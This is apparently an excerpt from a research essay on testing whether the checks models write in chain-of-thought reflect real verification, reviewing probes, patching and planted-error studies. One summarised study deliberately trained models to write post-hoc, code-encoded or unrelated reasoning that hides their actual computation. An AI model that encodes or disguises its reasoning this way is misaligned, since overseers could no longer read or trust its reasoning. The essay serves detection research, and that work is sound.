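Planting an error can test whether a passage that reads like a check works as one. Just before the check, the experimenter changes a correct result, say 95, to 85 and lets the model write the check. In a control, the experimenter rewords the line but keeps the 95. If the model rejects 70% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones, its verdict depends on correctness. If it writes "that works" equally often in both cases, the passage does not check for this kind of error, though it might still catch others, such as the mismatched numbers that Bertolazzi and colleagues'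 consistency heads detect. If the model goes back to 95 without comment, the test is inconclusive. The planted error could also trigger an extra check, so the experimenter should supply the same opening words, such as "Let me check:", in both conditions.

Whether four written checks catch more errors than one needs a separate test. Suppose each check catches 60% of errors. If the four are independent, only 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of errors get past all of them. If they repeat the same operation and miss the same errors, 40% get past, and three of the four checks add nothing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by letting the model write one, two, three or four checks after a planted error and recording how many errors remain uncaught.

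Experimenters should predict the result of an internal intervention, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did when they patched written steps. Here the experimenter saves the hidden states that seem to carry the comparison in a run with the wrong total, then patches them into a run with the right one. The model should then reject the 95 in its text. If patches from random positions have the same effect, the chosen states are not specific to the verdict. If the patch has no effect, the verdict may depend on other states, or a second mechanism may have taken over. A second mechanism seems to have taken over in the larger model that Lee and colleagues tested, which often recovered after losing 351 attention heads.

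The last test is to fix the word list, the judge's prompt and all thresholds, then apply them to models and tasks that weren't used to choose them. If the count no longer predicts caught errors, researchers can't use it there, although it may still be valid where they developed it. The new cases should include a model after further training, because if training doubles the model's verification count but the model catches no more errors, the count is a poor measure of verification. Cronbach and Meehl argue similarly that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores but not their performance in school.

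When two measures of the same construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong or whether the construct needs revising. Researchers can avoid this problem by building cases where they know the truth.

### Models trained to reason badly

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to have specific faults. They used three kinds of puzzle, such as finding the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of these without written reasoning and more than 90% with it. For each fault, the training set had 5,000 examples per puzzle:

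- Post-hoc reasoning: the prompt gives away the answer, and the model learns to write out the usual reasoning anyway.
- Encoded reasoning: the model learns to replace numbers and key words according to a fixed code.
- Internalised reasoning: the model learns to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, then give the right answer to the original one.

The researchers measured how the probability of the model's answer changed when they removed the reasoning (necessity), paraphrased it (paraphrasability), or replaced it with equally long reasoning about another puzzle (substantivity). If p is the answer's probability after the original reasoning and q its probability without any, then

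necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A value near 1 means the answer depends on the reasoning, and 0 means removing the reasoning makes no difference. The other two measures have the same form, with the sign reversed for paraphrasability.

Each measure mainly detected the fault it was designed to detect. Compared with the original model, necessity fell in the post-hoc version, paraphrasability fell in the encoded version, and substantivity fell in the internalised version. The signal from paraphrasing was clearest early in training and then tended to fade.

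The formula can exaggerate small effects when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.990, necessity is 0.82, compared with 0.91 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A high value therefore doesn't show that the model would have failed without its reasoning.

These faults were also easier to detect than natural ones would be. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, its prompt still contained the answer, so the model only had to copy it. In the substantivity test, the internalised model received the kind of irrelevant text it had learned to write. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that such interventions can take some models further from their training than others, and that the original model, which they used as the fault-free baseline, may have had faults of its own.

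None of the three versions had a fault specific to verification. A better test of the claim would compare two models that write the same four checks. One would be trained on traces in which checks reject wrong results, and the other on traces in which "that works" follows both right and wrong results. The word count would be four for both models, but a valid measure of verification would give them different scores.

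### A search with known dead ends

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) introduces ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown puzzle with six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. The model can write BACK to restore an earlier set of numbers. Every intermediate step has a definite label, based on whether the target is still reachable without going back. The labels show whether a particular BACK was necessary, which can rarely be determined for a "wait" in an ordinary trace. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, first on exploratory traces and then on about a million traces from a search program.

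Even labels like these need checking. In the paper's main example, the player has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The paper describes 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end, but 425 can still be reached from there: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be confined to the illustration. If the labelling program made it too, some BACKs labelled as necessary were unnecessary.

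Probes could predict from the model's hidden states whether its final answer would be correct. They did better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. The pattern was nearly the same in traces with at most eight BACKs, so a few traces with heavy backtracking do not explain it.

The researchers then tried to improve the model's reasoning by steering it with probe weights, differences between average states, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. No method helped consistently. In tests of attention heads on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than 5 answers, and the two settings that corrected 5 also made 4 and 3 correct answers wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering randomly chosen heads didn't help consistently either. When the researchers steered more often, more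 answers changed, but mainly for the worse.

A hidden state can therefore contain information about correctness without providing a simple way to control correctness. The test used 256 problems, so it could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points, and larger models may behave differently. The interventions did change how long the traces were and how often the model used BACK, so someone who only counted backtracks might have concluded that the interventions changed how well the model searched.

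### Recognising errors from the computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise wrong steps from the computation that produced them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates that part using a small number of active features. For each written step, they built a graph connecting the tokens and features that contributed to the output. A classifier then used statistics such as the number and strength of active features, and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the step was correct. A program labelled the steps as correct or incorrect for arithmetic and Boolean logic, and a larger language model labelled them for GSM8K.

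The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong steps. The last column shows the range when the classifier was trained on only one of the other two tasks.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 |

The graphs contained information that the simpler methods missed, but it transferred poorly, and some classifiers did worse than guessing on a new task. Training on all three tasks together brought the results for arithmetic and GSM8K back to about their original level and the result for Boolean logic to 0.65.

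Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The researchers found a highly active feature in the graph associated with multiplication. When they switched it off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. But this feature was in the last layer, where it could directly affect the next word. Switching it off may have stopped the model from writing a multiplication without fixing how it handles the order of operations.

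The method detects wrong steps, but a step can be right without any verification. To test for verification, one could train the same classifier to distinguish real checks from empty ones with matching wording. The researchers say the method takes too much computation for routine use. They did not apply it to reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to isolate.

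### Controls for a probe

A probe or classifier can score well without detecting anything useful, so the first safeguard is to state the chance level. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps in the graph study were wrong, so a program that called every step correct would be right 99.8% of the time. AUC avoids this problem but can hide a high false-alarm rate. To catch 95% of the errors, the graph classifier also had to flag 79% of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps, it would catch 190 of 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms. About 1 in 417 flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 1 in 500 of all steps.

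Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do without the information it is supposed to detect. Suppose a model really checks its answer in 80% of traces on half of the questions and in 20% of traces on the other half. A probe that only recognises the question can be right 80% of the time on new traces. If researchers shuffle the labels across all traces, accuracy falls to about 50%, so an original score of 82% looks excellent. If they shuffle only among traces for the same question, a retrained probe still scores about 80%, so nearly all of the apparent success came from recognising the question.

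A low score needs a different control, because the probe may be too weak to detect a real signal. Adding a faint artificial signal to the hidden states, as Han and colleagues did, tests whether the probe can detect a signal of that form.

A probe for verification should also outperform a classifier that sees only the words. Otherwise, it may be detecting only phrases like "let me check".

### What text alone allows

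A researcher who has finished traces but no access to the model's internals can run five of the eight tests: the labelling test, the control for length and difficulty, the two editing tests on the count, and the test on new models and tasks. These can show that a count depends on wording, but not that a passage with the right content reflects a check the model made.

To plant errors, whether to test a single check or a count of four, a researcher must be able to edit the model's own trace and let the model continue from it. This still uses only text, and it gives much stronger evidence, because a model cannot reliably reject wrong results and accept right ones unless something in its computation distinguishes them. It does not show where or when the model makes the comparison. If the model's provider does not allow such edits, a researcher can put a faulty solution in the question and ask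 the model to check it, but this tests verification on request rather than checks the model makes unprompted. The measures used by Liu and colleagues also require answer probabilities, while patching and probes require access to the hidden states.

Telling a model not to reason is a less reliable way to remove written reasoning than editing the reasoning section directly. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B Thinking still wrote an average of 575 tokens per problem on 500 GSM8K problems after being told not to reason. When the researchers forced its reasoning section closed in a smaller test of 50 problems, the median output fell to 6 tokens. A comparison of answers with and without written reasoning that relied on the instruction could have included written reasoning in both conditions.
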